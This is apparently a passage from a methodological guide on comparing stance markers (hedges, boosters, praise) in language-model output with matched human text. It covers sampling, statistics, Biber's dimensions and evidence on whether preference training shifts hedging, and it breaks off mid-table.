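Consumer products usually add a long system prompt, while researchers who use a developer interface can leave it out. One part of AI-Brown imitates the product by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo a leaked ChatGPT system prompt. Results can differ between the two settings, so researchers should state whether they are measuring the model or the product. When Nieth and colleagues varied the order, tone and formality of their prompts for spoken conversation, the models' ranking by distance from human text stayed the same, but the distances changed. Researchers who report the size of that distance should therefore test more than one wording of the prompt.

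**Temperature** controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. At 0, the model takes the most probable continuation, and at 1 it samples from its own probabilities. AI-Brown has texts at both settings for most models. Those at 1 tended to wander off topic, while those at 0 sometimes got stuck in a loop. In AI-Koditex, one Gemini 1.5 Pro text repeated "proti" ("against") so many times that "proti proti proti" became one of the ten most frequent phrases in the whole corpus. A loop on "perhaps" would inflate a hedge rate in the same way, so it helps to check the texts with the highest rates before averaging.

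**Length.** Text length affects the comparison because markers that cluster at the start or end of a reply have a lower rate in a longer text. Asking a model for a certain length does not guarantee it. Milička and colleagues asked the instruct models for at least five thousand words, more than the technical limits allowed. At temperature 1, GPT-4 wrote about 630 words per English text and an experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro about 2,500, partly because older models had a lower limit. For continuations, comparing the same number of words after the cut solves the problem. Nieth and colleagues truncated all texts, human and model, at 400 tokens (somewhat fewer words) or the end of the next sentence. Truncation works badly for conversation, because the first 200 words of a long reply include its greeting and opening praise but not its ending. Asking the model to match the length of the human reply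 is fairer, although a request for brevity may itself remove some hedges.

GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 7.0% of the English texts with the ChatGPT system prompt and none with the short prompt at the same temperature. Refusals probably fall on particular subjects, so the remaining model texts no longer match the full human set. If the human versions of the refused texts have 20 hedges per 1,000 words and the others have 12, keeping the refused texts raises the human average from 12.0 to about 12.6. The model then seems to hedge slightly less, compared with humans, than it really does. The remedy is to drop each human text whose model counterpart is missing and to report how many pairs were lost. Models sometimes write a different, "safer" story without openly refusing. Milička and colleagues kept those texts because they show an effect of training.

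Instruct models often begin with a stock opening such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation in a similar style:". In a 200-word reply, one "certainly" adds 5 boosters per 1,000 words, almost as many as Hyland found in whole research articles. Milička and colleagues provide the texts both with and without these openings. For a continuation, the version without them is the better match, because the human author wrote no such line. In an assistant's reply, the opening should stay in, because the user reads it and it may contain praise such as "Great question". A second count should leave it out. Nieth and colleagues keep the model from writing its own opening by starting its turn with "Certainly, here is my answer:". The model then goes straight to the text, but the cheerful phrase could affect the tone of what follows.

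### Human text that a machine may have helped to write

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and "human" text from after that date may be partly a model's work. If a share *s* of the baseline has the model's marker rate, then:

measured gap = (1 − s) × true gap

If people use 12 hedges per 1,000 words, a model uses 20, and the model wrote a quarter of the baseline text, the baseline rate rises from 12 to 14 and the measured gap shrinks from 8 to 6. The bias is always towards finding no difference. It is hard to correct because *s*, the machine-written share, is usually unknown and people may edit a model's text before they post it.

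The simplest way to keep machine-written text out of the human baseline is to use older text. Nieth and colleagues use only data from before ChatGPT's release, and Milička and colleagues chose BE21 partly because its texts are early enough to be "likely purely human-authored". For Czech, they also removed translations, which may have involved machine translation. However, topics and usage change, and a public text from 2018 may be in the model's training data. If the model reproduces a memorised passage, its output will look very human, so any long word-for-word matches between its text and the human reference should be removed.

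Newly collected conversations can't predate generative AI, so keeping AI text out of them depends on supervision. Schoenegger and colleagues, who collected their chats in February 2025, told participants they would be excluded for using generative AI and asked the quiz takers afterwards whether they had used any. The three-minute limit per question also left little time for copying. A study that pays people to write feedback at home over several days would have much weaker protection.

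### A sampling plan

The following plan suits a study of how much an assistant's use of hedges, boosters and praise differs from that of people doing the same tasks. The figures are illustrative, and all the human texts date from before 30 November 2022.

| Register | Human texts | Number of texts | Words per text, on average | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on a draft | Replies on critique forums | 600 | 200 | 120,000 |
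| Personal advice | Replies on advice forums | 600 | 200 | 120,000 |
| Factual questions | Replies on question-and-answer sites | 600 | 200 | 120,000 |
| How-to instructions | Published guides | 300 | 400 | 120,000 |
| Continued prose | Articles and stories, after a 500-word opening | 300 | 400 | 120,000 |
| Total | | 2,400 | 250 | 600,000 |

Each author and each discussion thread supplies only one text, so a prolific volunteer can't dominate a register. The assistant answers the same 2,400 prompts once each at temperature 1, with a system prompt only where continued prose needs one. Its target length is based on the human text, rounded to the nearest 50 words. Any base model is used only for the continued prose. Results are reported separately for each register, because an overall average would depend on the arbitrary decision to weight all five equally.

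At 15 hedges per 1,000 words, each register has about 1,800 hedges on each side. Hedges cluster in some texts, and if that triples the variance expected from chance alone, the 95% margin on the human gap is about 1.7 per 1,000 words. The study would then detect a true gap of 2.5 per 1,000 words about 80% of the time. For praise, the study can also estimate the share of the 600 feedback replies that contain any, with a margin of about 4 percentage points. The 200-word replies are too short for a reliable Biber profile of each text, since Nieth and colleagues treat 400 tokens as the minimum. A multidimensional analysis should use the two registers with longer texts.

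A smaller second run tests whether the main result depends on the settings. It uses 100 prompts from each register and makes one change at a time: using the product's system prompt, setting the temperature to 0, removing the target length, or rewording the request. This produces 2,000 more texts. If the gap between human and assistant text changes sign in any of these conditions, the main result is due to the setting, not the model.

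Hand-labelling limits the plan more than the number of texts does. Suppose people label 10,000 words of human text and 10,000 words of model text in each of the five registers, or 100,000 words in all. With a recall of about 60%, a corrected rate of 15 could then be anywhere from 13.2 to 17.3, even if precision were known exactly. Pooling the five human samples, and separately the five model samples, narrows the range to 14.2 to 15.9. Pooling is safe only if the word list has similar recall in all five registers, so the labelling should come first, while the list can still be changed.

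## Score the difference from human text

After counting markers in matched texts, researchers can compare the rate of each marker, which shows whether a model hedges or boosts more than people do. They can also combine many features into a few scores that place each text on a scale such as "involved" to "informational". These scores describe the wider register, and readers can easily mistake a change in them for a change in stance.

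### Rates, ratios and intervals

Suppose a model uses 3.0 hedges per 1,000 words and people in the same situation use 5.0. The human gap is 3.0 − 5.0 = −2.0. The ratio is 3.0 ÷ 5.0 = 0.6, and its logarithm to base 2, the log ratio, is −0.74. A log ratio of 0 means equal rates, 1 means double the human rate, and −1 means half of it. Unlike percentages, log ratios are symmetrical. Reversing the comparison, so that people are measured against the model, changes the percentage difference from −40% to +67% but the log ratio only from −0.74 to +0.74.

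Giving both the difference and the log ratio is useful because a rare marker can have a large ratio but hardly affect the text. A fall from 0.2 to 0.1 per 1,000 words is a log ratio of −1, but it removes only one marker from every 10,000 words. The log ratio is also undefined if one side has no markers, which can happen with praise. Adding 0.5 to both counts before calculating the rates is a common fix.

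The average hedge rate can depend on whether texts are pooled or their separate rates are averaged. Pooling gives longer texts more weight, while averaging the rates gives every text the same weight. Suppose one reply has 2 hedges in 100 words and another has 3 in 900. Together they have 5 hedges in 1,000 words, a pooled rate of 5.0 per 1,000 words. Their separate rates are 20.0 and 3.3, which average 11.7. In the invented example below, every text has 1,000 words, so the two methods agree.

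| Prompt | Hedges, human text | Hedges, model text | Model − human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Average | 5.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |

An effect size expresses the gap relative to how widely values spread around their average, usually measured by the standard deviation. The five differences average −2.0 and have a standard deviation of 1.4, so the paired effect size is −2.0 ÷ 1.4 = −1.4. Dividing by the standard deviation of the texts themselves, about 2.0, gives −1.0. The paired figure is larger in magnitude because prompts that draw many hedges from people also tend to draw more from the model, and subtraction removes that shared variation. Researchers who report an effect size should therefore specify which standard deviation they used.

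A bootstrap interval shows how much a result depends on which texts happened to be in the sample. A program draws five pairs at random from the five in the table, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some pairs appear twice and others not at all. One draw might contain pairs 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, which give a gap of −2.4 and a log ratio of −0.71. The program repeats this thousands of times and keeps the middle 95% of the results. For these five pairs, the interval for the gap runs from −3.0 to −0.8. (Five pairs are far too few in practice, and intervals from such small samples tend to be too narrow.)

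The program should draw whole texts, not single words, because hedges cluster in some texts. It should draw texts by the same author or from the same reply as a group.

### ChatGPT and student essays

*Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of marker rates. It compares 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 that ChatGPT, using GPT-4, wrote on the same eight topics, such as fox hunting and the lottery. Jiang and Hyland searched for the markers in Hyland's scheme and read every hit to check that it expressed stance. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

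| Marker | ChatGPT, per 1,000 words | Students, per 1,000 words | Difference | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 7.46 | 21.25 | −13.8 | −1.51 |
| Boosters | 3.05 | 9.88 | −6.8 | −1.70 |
| Attitude markers | 1.68 | 3.22 | −1.5 | −0.94 |
| Self-mention | 0.08 | 3.20 | −3.1 | −5.28 |

ChatGPT used about a third as many hedges as the students and about a third as many boosters. Its essays mark both doubt and certainty less often, so they can't be described simply as more confident or more cautious than the students' essays.

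"Would" accounts for more than half of the hedge gap. It makes up 599 of the students' 1,659 hedges but only 18 of ChatGPT's 543. Without it, the rates are 13.6 for the students and 7.2 for ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks from 13.8 to 6.4. Many uses of "would" in such essays probably describe what would follow from a policy, as in a student's sentence about people losing their jobs if boxing were banned. ChatGPT used some other hedges more than the students did, including "often", which it used 2.7 times as frequently.

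The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. The research articles Hyland studied had 14.5 hedges per 1,000 words, so ChatGPT's gap from them is about 7 per 1,000, half its gap from the student essays. Jiang and Hyland suggest that the students may have overloaded their essays with stance markers.

Jiang and Hyland tested the differences with log-likelihood, which compares the actual counts with those expected if both corpora had the same rate. A value above 3.8 is significant at the 5% level, and they found 518 for hedges and 37 for attitude markers. The test treats every word as an independent observation, so clustering inflates the values. If clustering tripled the variance, dividing both values by three would roughly correct for it, and both would still be well above 3.8.

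The published prompt raises a harder problem because it requests 16 essays on transport at once. Essays from a single reply probably resemble each other, which would leave far fewer than 145 independent texts. The prompt also tells ChatGPT to write as "an expert in academic writing". Hyland's *Rethinking AI in Writing Pedagogy*, a review of this series of studies, instead describes a prompt for a "competent university-student writer" and states that ChatGPT generated each essay independently. The two accounts imply different baselines and different ways of drawing the bootstrap samples.

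Jiang and Hyland's *Rhetorical distinctions* (2025) also reports fewer hedges, boosters and attitude markers in ChatGPT's essays, and their *Does ChatGPT write like a student?* (2025) examines how the essays address the reader. Both papers use the same 290 essays, so they add detail but don't replicate the result. The gap may be smaller in other registers. *Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics* found hedges and boosters prominent in both the human and ChatGPT articles, though ChatGPT again used fewer attitude markers and no self-mention.

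### Multidimensional analysis, step by step

Multidimensional analysis describes the whole register, while marker rates cover only a few words at a time. In 1988, Biber used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of features whose rates rise and fall together across texts. Each group forms a dimension, and each feature has a loading, a number that shows how strongly it is associated with the dimension and whether the association is positive or negative. Biber interpreted six dimensions. The table uses his loadings as reprinted by Nieth and colleagues.

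| Dimension | High scores | Low scores | Stance features that raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | Hedges, emphatics, amplifiers, possibility modals ("might"), private verbs ("think") |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | None |
| 3 | Explicit reference | Reference that depends on the situation | None |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral | Prediction modals ("would"), necessity modals ("must") |
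| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | None |
| 6 | Elaborated while speaking | Integrated | Clauses such as "it is possible that" |

Stance features are spread across three of the six dimensions. "Seem" and "appear" belong to a seventh dimension that researchers rarely use, and downtoners such as "slightly" don't count towards any.

Scoring a corpus on existing dimensions takes four steps:

1. Count each feature in each text and convert the counts to rates.
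2. Standardise each rate by subtracting the feature's average in a reference corpus and dividing by its standard deviation there. If the reference texts average 5.0 hedges per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 2.0, a text with 3.0 has a standardised value of −1.0. Without this step, very frequent features such as nouns would swamp the rest.
3. For each dimension, add the standardised values of the features with positive loadings and subtract those of the features with negative loadings.
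4. Compare the average score of the model texts with that of the matched human texts.

The University of Bamberg's guide *Dimension scores* gives the rule in step 3, which weights every feature equally. Nieth and colleagues describe a version that weights each feature by its loading. The two versions give different numbers, so a study has to use the same one throughout. It also has to keep the same reference corpus, since a new average or standard deviation changes every score.

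Researchers can also run a new factor analysis on their own texts. Carnegie Mellon University's *Introduction to the mda.biber R package* recommends at least five times as many texts as features, or 335 texts for 67 features. The new dimensions may suit the texts better, but scores on them can't be compared with scores from studies that use Biber's dimensions.

### The benchmark by Milička and colleagues

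Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, scored 16 models on these dimensions. They used the continuations of human texts in AI-Brown. For each dimension, the benchmark score is:

average of (human second part − model continuation) ÷ standard error of (human second part − human first part)

The denominator is needed because human texts also change as they go on. In the English corpus, the second parts scored 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1 than the first parts, meaning they were more informational. A model that reproduced the opening's style exactly would therefore appear 1.5 points too involved.

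The formula subtracts the model's score from the human score, so a positive result means that the model scored lower. The human gap is the reverse, model minus human. In their discussion, however, Milička and colleagues describe how the models moved the text, writing that most shifted towards the negative pole of Dimension 1, which the formula would turn into a positive score. Their table of dimensions also puts explicit reference at the negative pole of Dimension 3, although its features, such as relative clauses and nominalizations, have positive loadings in Biber's analysis. Anyone who reuses the scores should recompute one model's average from the published data to see which convention a chart follows.

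**Size of the corpus.** A standard error is a standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of texts, so it shrinks as the corpus grows. The benchmark score then rises even if the models write exactly as before. Suppose the models shift the texts by 3 points and the difference between the two human parts has a standard deviation of 8:

| Number of texts | Standard error | Score |
|---|---|---|
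| 125 | 0.72 | 4.2 |
| 500 | 0.36 | 8.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.18 | 16.8 |

This affects the benchmark's comparison of English with Czech. The Czech corpus has 676 texts and the English one 500, which makes Czech scores about 16% higher for the same shift in standard deviations. A model's overall score is the length of the vector of its scores on each dimension, and the Czech analysis has eight dimensions to the English six. If a model shifts about equally on each, that adds another 15%. The best Czech model scored close to 40 overall, and even the worst English results were barely above that. Correcting for both effects would lower the 40 to about 30. The models probably do imitate Czech less well than English, but by less than the published scores suggest.

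The remedy is to divide the difference by the standard deviation, or to divide a published score by the square root of the number of texts. The strongest colour in the benchmark's English chart represents 50 standard errors, which is about 2.2 standard deviations with 500 texts.

Milička and colleagues tested 33 combinations of model and settings on six dimensions, making 198 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, about ten of these would appear significant by chance, so they used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Most models' English texts were more informational, more explicit in their references and less abstract than the human texts, but differed little in narrative style and spoken-style elaboration. Some models, mainly base models, stayed very close to the human texts, and newer or larger models were not reliably closer.

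One dimension in the Czech analysis runs from "attitudinal" to "factual", which is closer to stance than any of Biber's six dimensions. Most models shifted the texts towards the factual end. They also used less language that addresses the reader, though a model continuing a text has no user to address.

### Comparing features one at a time

The dimension scores don't show which features changed. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2025) compares all 67 features separately in human texts and in continuations by six versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. The instruct models received about 500 words of human text and a request for exactly 500 more in the same style, tone and diction, according to *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing* (Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). These models still used more nominalizations ("the implementation of the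 plan"), more present participial clauses and more "that" clauses as subjects than people did. This style puts more information into nouns and uses fewer separate statements.

The model families differed, however, in their use of downtoners. GPT-4o used them more than people did, and the Llama 3 models used them less. A general claim that AI writing softens its statements more than human writing, or less, would therefore be wrong about one of the families.

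Rallapalli and colleagues tested 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, with prompts that gave only a title and no human text to imitate. Their analysis covered 467,985 texts in eight genres, from recipes to research abstracts. They divided each feature's average rate in model text by its average rate in human text. All 11 models underused downtoners. GPT-4o was not among them, so it is unclear whether its different result in the earlier study comes from the model or the prompt.

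Nominalizations were again among the five most overused features, but so were contractions such as "can't", which raise Dimension 1 and are typical of conversation. The models' style was therefore not simply more academic. The most underused features included "though" and "although", which writers often use to qualify a claim. These words were rare even in human text, at about one per 1,000 words or fewer, so a large ratio can reflect a small absolute difference.

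The two studies can both be right about how well models adapt to a genre, though they seem to disagree. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, a researcher on the Reinhart study says that models "don't necessarily adapt to the writing style". Rallapalli and colleagues found that genre affected the features more than whether a human or any particular model wrote the text. A model's recipes can look much more like human recipes than like its own poems, while its recipes and poems both still differ from those of human writers.

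### One distance for all features

Nieth and colleagues measured how far seven instruct models were from people in five registers. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares whole sets of texts. It gives each pair of texts a similarity between 0 and 1 according to their 67 standardised features. The squared distance is then:

average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts

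If the two sets have the same mix of features, the three terms nearly cancel. Unlike a comparison of averages, MMD also responds to differences in spread and in which features occur together.

Even two random samples of human text have a nonzero distance between them, so Nieth and colleagues measured it by repeatedly drawing separate samples from the human texts. The distance fell steeply as the samples grew from 50 to 400 texts, so MMD values, like the benchmark scores, are comparable only at a fixed sample size. With 600 texts, 95% of the squared distances between human samples were below about 0.0025 in every register. All seven models' squared distances from human text exceeded that limit in all five registers.

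Qwen models were closest to human text in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B was closest in academic writing and how-to articles. The distances were largest in conversation, where every model also scored as less involved than people on Dimension 1. Giving the models up to three human examples usually reduced the distance only a little.

MMD has no direction, so a model that hedges far too much and one that hedges far too little can be equally far from human text. Hedges are also only one of the 67 features, so even a large change in them may hardly alter the total. MMD can show that two sets of texts differ, but explaining why requires looking at the individual features.

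The names of the dimensions can mislead in a similar way. Nieth and colleagues found that human how-to articles scored higher than the models' on Dimension 4, "overt expression of persuasion". The score adds up infinitives, conditional clauses and modals such as "must" and "will", among other features. The human writers may simply have written more sentences like "if the glue is wet, you should wait".

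### Dimension 1 puts hedges and boosters together

Dimension 1 causes the most trouble for research on stance. It combines 28 features, of which 23 raise the score. Those 23 include hedges, emphatics and amplifiers, because people use all three more often in conversation than in informational prose. Removing either hedges or boosters therefore lowers a text's score.

The invented example below uses only four of the 28 features. The values are standardised, with the human average at 0, and nouns lower the score.

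| Model | Hedges | Emphatics | Amplifiers | Nouns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hedges less | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| B, boosts less | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C, uses more nouns | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| D, hedges less and boosts more | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Models A, B and C have the same score for different reasons, and only A and B differ from people in their use of stance markers. Model D has changed most in how certain it sounds, but its score equals the human average.

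Real comparisons show both patterns. In the essays Jiang and Hyland compared, hedges and boosters fell together, as they usually do when human writers move from conversation to informational prose. In the persuasion experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, the models used fewer hedges than the human advisers but more maximizers such as "completely", which belong with Biber's amplifiers. These two changes would partly cancel on Dimension 1. Biber's dimensions describe how features vary together in human texts, but training can separate those features.

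The shift that Milička and colleagues found on Dimension 1 is not evidence that models hedge less, because longer words and more adjectives before nouns also lower the score. Nieth and colleagues found longer words in all seven models and every register, and more adjectives before nouns in nearly all cases. These changes could produce a clear shift even if hedging stayed the same.

The Dimension 1 score is insensitive to hedging. If every feature has equal weight, a fall of one standard deviation in the hedge rate lowers the score by one point, which is less than the 1.5-point difference between the first and second parts of the same human texts. Biber's hedge feature also omits many academic hedges, such as "suggest".

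Praise has no Biber feature of its own and can even lower the Dimension 1 score. The adjective in "an excellent plan" lowers it, as any adjective before a noun does.

Any study that reports dimension scores should give the hedge, booster and praise rates beside them, each with an interval. It can also recalculate Dimension 1 without its stance features. If the gap between model and human text hardly changes, the gap comes mainly from other features of the register.

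Researchers can compare the balance between hedging and boosting by subtracting the log ratio for boosters from the log ratio for hedges. A positive result means that the model uses more hedges per booster than people do. For Jiang and Hyland's essays, the result is −1.51 − (−1.70), or about 0.18 when calculated from the unrounded ratios. Even if every marker were independent, the 95% interval would run from −0.07 to 0.44, so the counts show no clear difference in balance. Without "would", the result rises to 0.78. ChatGPT then has 2.4 hedges for every booster and the students 1.4, which makes ChatGPT the more cautious writer by this measure, although it still hedges only about half as often. Researchers should therefore decide whether to count "would" before they make the comparison, and report the result both ways.

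## Find out whether preference training caused the shift

Training after pretraining clearly changes a model's vocabulary, including some of its hedges, but it is harder to show that preference training is responsible. The best evidence is an experiment in which an image-description model hedged much more after preference training. Most other studies either compare a base model with a finished instruct model, which has also had instruction tuning, or test what judges like without training a model on their choices. Judges disagree about hedges, so preference training could raise the hedge rate in one setting and lower it in another.

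### Base models against instruct models

The simplest test is to give a base model and its instruct model the same text to continue. Reinhart and colleagues did this with Llama 3, and the instruct models differed more from human writing than the base models did. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in five genres, including news and college essays. Among continuations within 20% of the length of the human original, Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 98.5% of those from instruct models and 9.2% of those from base models.

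That is a very large change in style, but a detector doesn't show which features produced it, so hedges could account for much of the difference or none of it. Developers also probably train detectors mainly on text from assistants, which would make base-model text harder to detect. Anand and colleagues avoided this problem with a second measure, which looked for word-for-word matches between each text and a huge collection of public writing from before 2023. In every genre, the human texts had the longest matches on average, followed by the base models' texts and then the instruct models'.

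Juzek and Ward name individual words, but their most striking increases depend on very few occurrences. The instruct model used "nuanced" 84 times as often as the base model, but the base model's text contained it only once or twice, and a single extra occurrence would have cut that ratio sharply. "Radar" rose by 2,590% because several of the abstracts were about radar and only the instruct model kept using the word. Results for common hedges such as "may" are much less likely to be distorted by a few chance occurrences or by the topics of the abstracts.

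A larger sample would still not show which part of the training caused the shift. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause because they know of no evidence that instruction tuning, safety work or tool-use training leads models to overuse words. This argument by elimination fails if one of those other kinds of training does contribute to the overuse.

### A study that found no difference

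Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, concludes that instruction tuning and preference training have no significant effect on style. Mahapatra had 13 models write 1,000 texts each on 15 topics, such as remote work, and counted 24 features, including headers, semicolons and hedges. Dividing a feature's frequency by its frequency in human text gives an amplification ratio, and the average of these ratios is the model's score. Four of the comparisons were between a base model and an instruct model:

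| Pair | Base | Instruct | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

None of the changes is statistically significant, but that doesn't show the pairs are equal, because the test has so little power that it can't distinguish even a thirteenfold increase from chance. Three of the four scores rose. The Mistral row pairs version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the instruct model, so it doesn't compare one model before and after training.

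The human baseline adds to the problem. It consists of 100,000 documents from the Pile or, for the OLMo models, from Dolma. Both collections of training text mix many registers, while all 15 prompts request expository essays. Headers make up 0.034% of the Pile sample but only 0.000042% of the Dolma sample. The OLMo instruct model therefore uses headers 2,097 times as often as the human writers in Dolma, but the ratio for the same texts would be 2.6 if the baseline were the Pile. Headers account for nearly 90 of the 104.6 points in the model's score.

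Hedges hardly affect such an average. Mahapatra counts five of them ("might", "could", "possibly", "perhaps" and "maybe"), and across all models they occur at 83% of the human frequency. If training doubled a model's ratio from 0.83 to 1.66, its score would rise by only 0.03. The scores are therefore compatible with training having greatly increased hedging, greatly reduced it, or left it unchanged. Mahapatra attributes the unusual style to people mostly asking assistants for expository text, which is only a small part of the training corpus. That is a good reason to match registers, but it isn't evidence about what training does.

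### Comparing human, base and instruct text

The Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) compares base and instruct models with human text to show whether training moved a model towards human usage or away from it. Comparing only the two models doesn't show this. *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026) and *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) apply TPS to six families of open models. As in the study by Juzek and Ward, the models continued medical abstracts that had been cut in half. The 42,000 abstracts date from 2012 to 2021.

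TPS uses prevalence instead of a marker rate. A program takes a window of 50 words from each text, at the same relative position in the human, base and instruct versions, and records whether a given word occurs there at all. The word's prevalence is the share of windows that contain it, so one text that repeats the word ten times can't distort the result. If H, B and I are the prevalences in human, base and instruct text, then:

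TPS = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

The first part is the instruct model's lead over human text or over the base model, whichever is smaller. The second part subtracts any lead the base model already had over human text. Suppose a hedge has a prevalence of 0.010 in human text, 0.012 in base text and 0.030 in instruct text:

TPS = min(0.020, 0.018) − max(0, 0.002) = 0.018 − 0.002 = 0.016

Averaged over the six families, "could" has one of the highest scores of any word, at 0.053. But base models already used "suggest" in 9.6 percentage points more windows than human authors did, and instruct models in 9.3 points more, so later training hardly changed it. Base models also overused "may", by 3.0 points. Overuse of different hedges can therefore arise at different stages of training, and a rise in "could" doesn't establish that the overall hedge rate rose.

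Training also moved some kinds of words towards human usage. When Juzek and colleagues scored all words together, instruct models were closer to human text than their base models were in five of the six families. When they scored only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the base models were closer in four families. The common complaint that training makes models write less like people applies mainly to these four word classes.

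TPS is a tool for finding overused words, and it can mislead when used to test whether training removed a hedge. In the table below, which uses invented prevalences, a hedge that training removed and a hedge that the base model already underused both score −0.020. A negative score therefore doesn't show that training removed a hedge. Juzek and colleagues avoid this mistake by setting negative scores to zero when they report results.

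| Case | H | B | I | Training shift (I − B) | TPS | Mirrored score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training adds a hedge | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.030 | +0.018 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| Training removes a hedge | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.010 | −0.018 | −0.020 | 0.016 |
| The base model already underused the hedge | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| Training strengthens a habit of the base model | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 | +0.010 | 0 | −0.020 |

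The mirrored score in the last column detects lost markers. To derive it, count the windows that do not contain the hedge. Their shares are 1 − H, 1 − B and 1 − I, and putting these into the TPS formula reverses every subtraction. For example, (1 − I) − (1 − H) = H − I. The result is:

mirrored score = min(H − I, B − I) − max(0, H − B)

This metric is the reference's own adaptation, not a published one. It is positive only when the instruct model uses a marker less than both the base model and human writers do, so it distinguishes the second case from the third.

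The last case shows why a score of zero doesn't mean that training had no effect. The difference I − B already leaves out the base model's habit, and the formula then subtracts it again. Researchers should therefore report I − B next to either score.

Both scores also work better for single words than for whole categories. At 20 hedges per 1,000 words, a 50-word window contains one hedge on average, and if hedges fall at random, 63% of windows contain at least one. Doubling the rate to 40 raises that share only to 86%, so the marker rate is a better measure of hedges as a whole.

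The method also needs changes before it can measure self-mention or praise. Both studies began by having a language model delete first- and second-person comments from the texts. That makes sense for medical abstracts, but in an assistant's replies it could remove "I think" and most of the praise.

Despite its name, TPS can't separate the effect of preference training from that of instruction tuning, as Ming and colleagues acknowledge.

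### What judges reward

If preference training raises the rate of a marker, the judges' choices should favour answers that contain it, or answers with some other feature that tends to accompany it. Researchers can test this without training a model. Juzek and Ward did so for the words in their Llama comparison, giving each word an LHF-Score (LHF stands for "learning from human feedback"):

LHF-Score = percentage increase from base to instruct ÷ 1,000

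A text's score is the sum of its words' scores. The instruct model wrote hundreds of abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. For 30 of these sets, the researchers chose a high-scoring and a low-scoring abstract of about the same length. They recruited participants from the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. Participants preferred the high-scoring abstract in 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings that remained after exclusions.

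The evidence for this preference is weaker than the published significance tests suggest. The main test treats every rating as independent, although the ratings concern only 30 pairs of abstracts. A second analysis allows for differences between pairs and between participants. It gives the same estimate of 52.4%, but tests whether that figure differs from zero instead of from 50%, which would be an even split. The standard error implied by the published figures is about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 49.3% to 55.5%. That range includes both no preference and a preference more than twice as strong as the estimate.

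"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, doesn't fit the theory well. Participants chose the high-scoring abstract 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time when it did not. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off.

Research on hedges themselves has found larger effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Openings with no marker of certainty or uncertainty scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing uncertainty −1.86. Under the standard scoring rule, the 5.89-point gap between unmarked and uncertain openings means that a judge would choose the unmarked one more than 99% of the time.

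The preference data used to train that reward model was far less one-sided. Zhou and colleagues found expressions of uncertainty in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. The reward model may have exaggerated this slight preference. It may also have scored openings oddly because they contained no answer, so the exact size of the gap in its scores means little.

In the same data, expressions of certainty were slightly less common in the chosen texts (2.72%) than in the rejected ones (2.95%). These judges preferred plain statements to ones marked as certain or uncertain. Training on such choices could reduce both hedges and boosters, as in the ChatGPT essays that Jiang and Hyland studied.

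More recent AI judges also penalise hedges in research papers. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference submissions in a more confident and a less confident style, and told it to keep the content the same. The confident versions had 0.8 hedges per 1,000 words and the cautious ones 13.6. Six AI reviewers then scored both versions. All six scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7.0 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but not the cautious one for 21.0% of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%.

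The two versions also differed in their boosters, so Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed one kind of marker at a time. Adding hedges to the confident papers lowered the scores from all three reviewers they tested. Removing boosters had a smaller effect, which was significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hedges therefore seem to matter more than boosters here, but the original papers had only 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words by the same count, so the cautious versions are an unusually large change.

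AI judges have the opposite preference when they score descriptions of images. Liang and colleagues took 96 answers about images, changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". All three judges gave the altered answers higher scores, even though the claims were the same. The added openings may explain part of the increase.

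| Judge | Material | Response to hedges |
|---|---|---|
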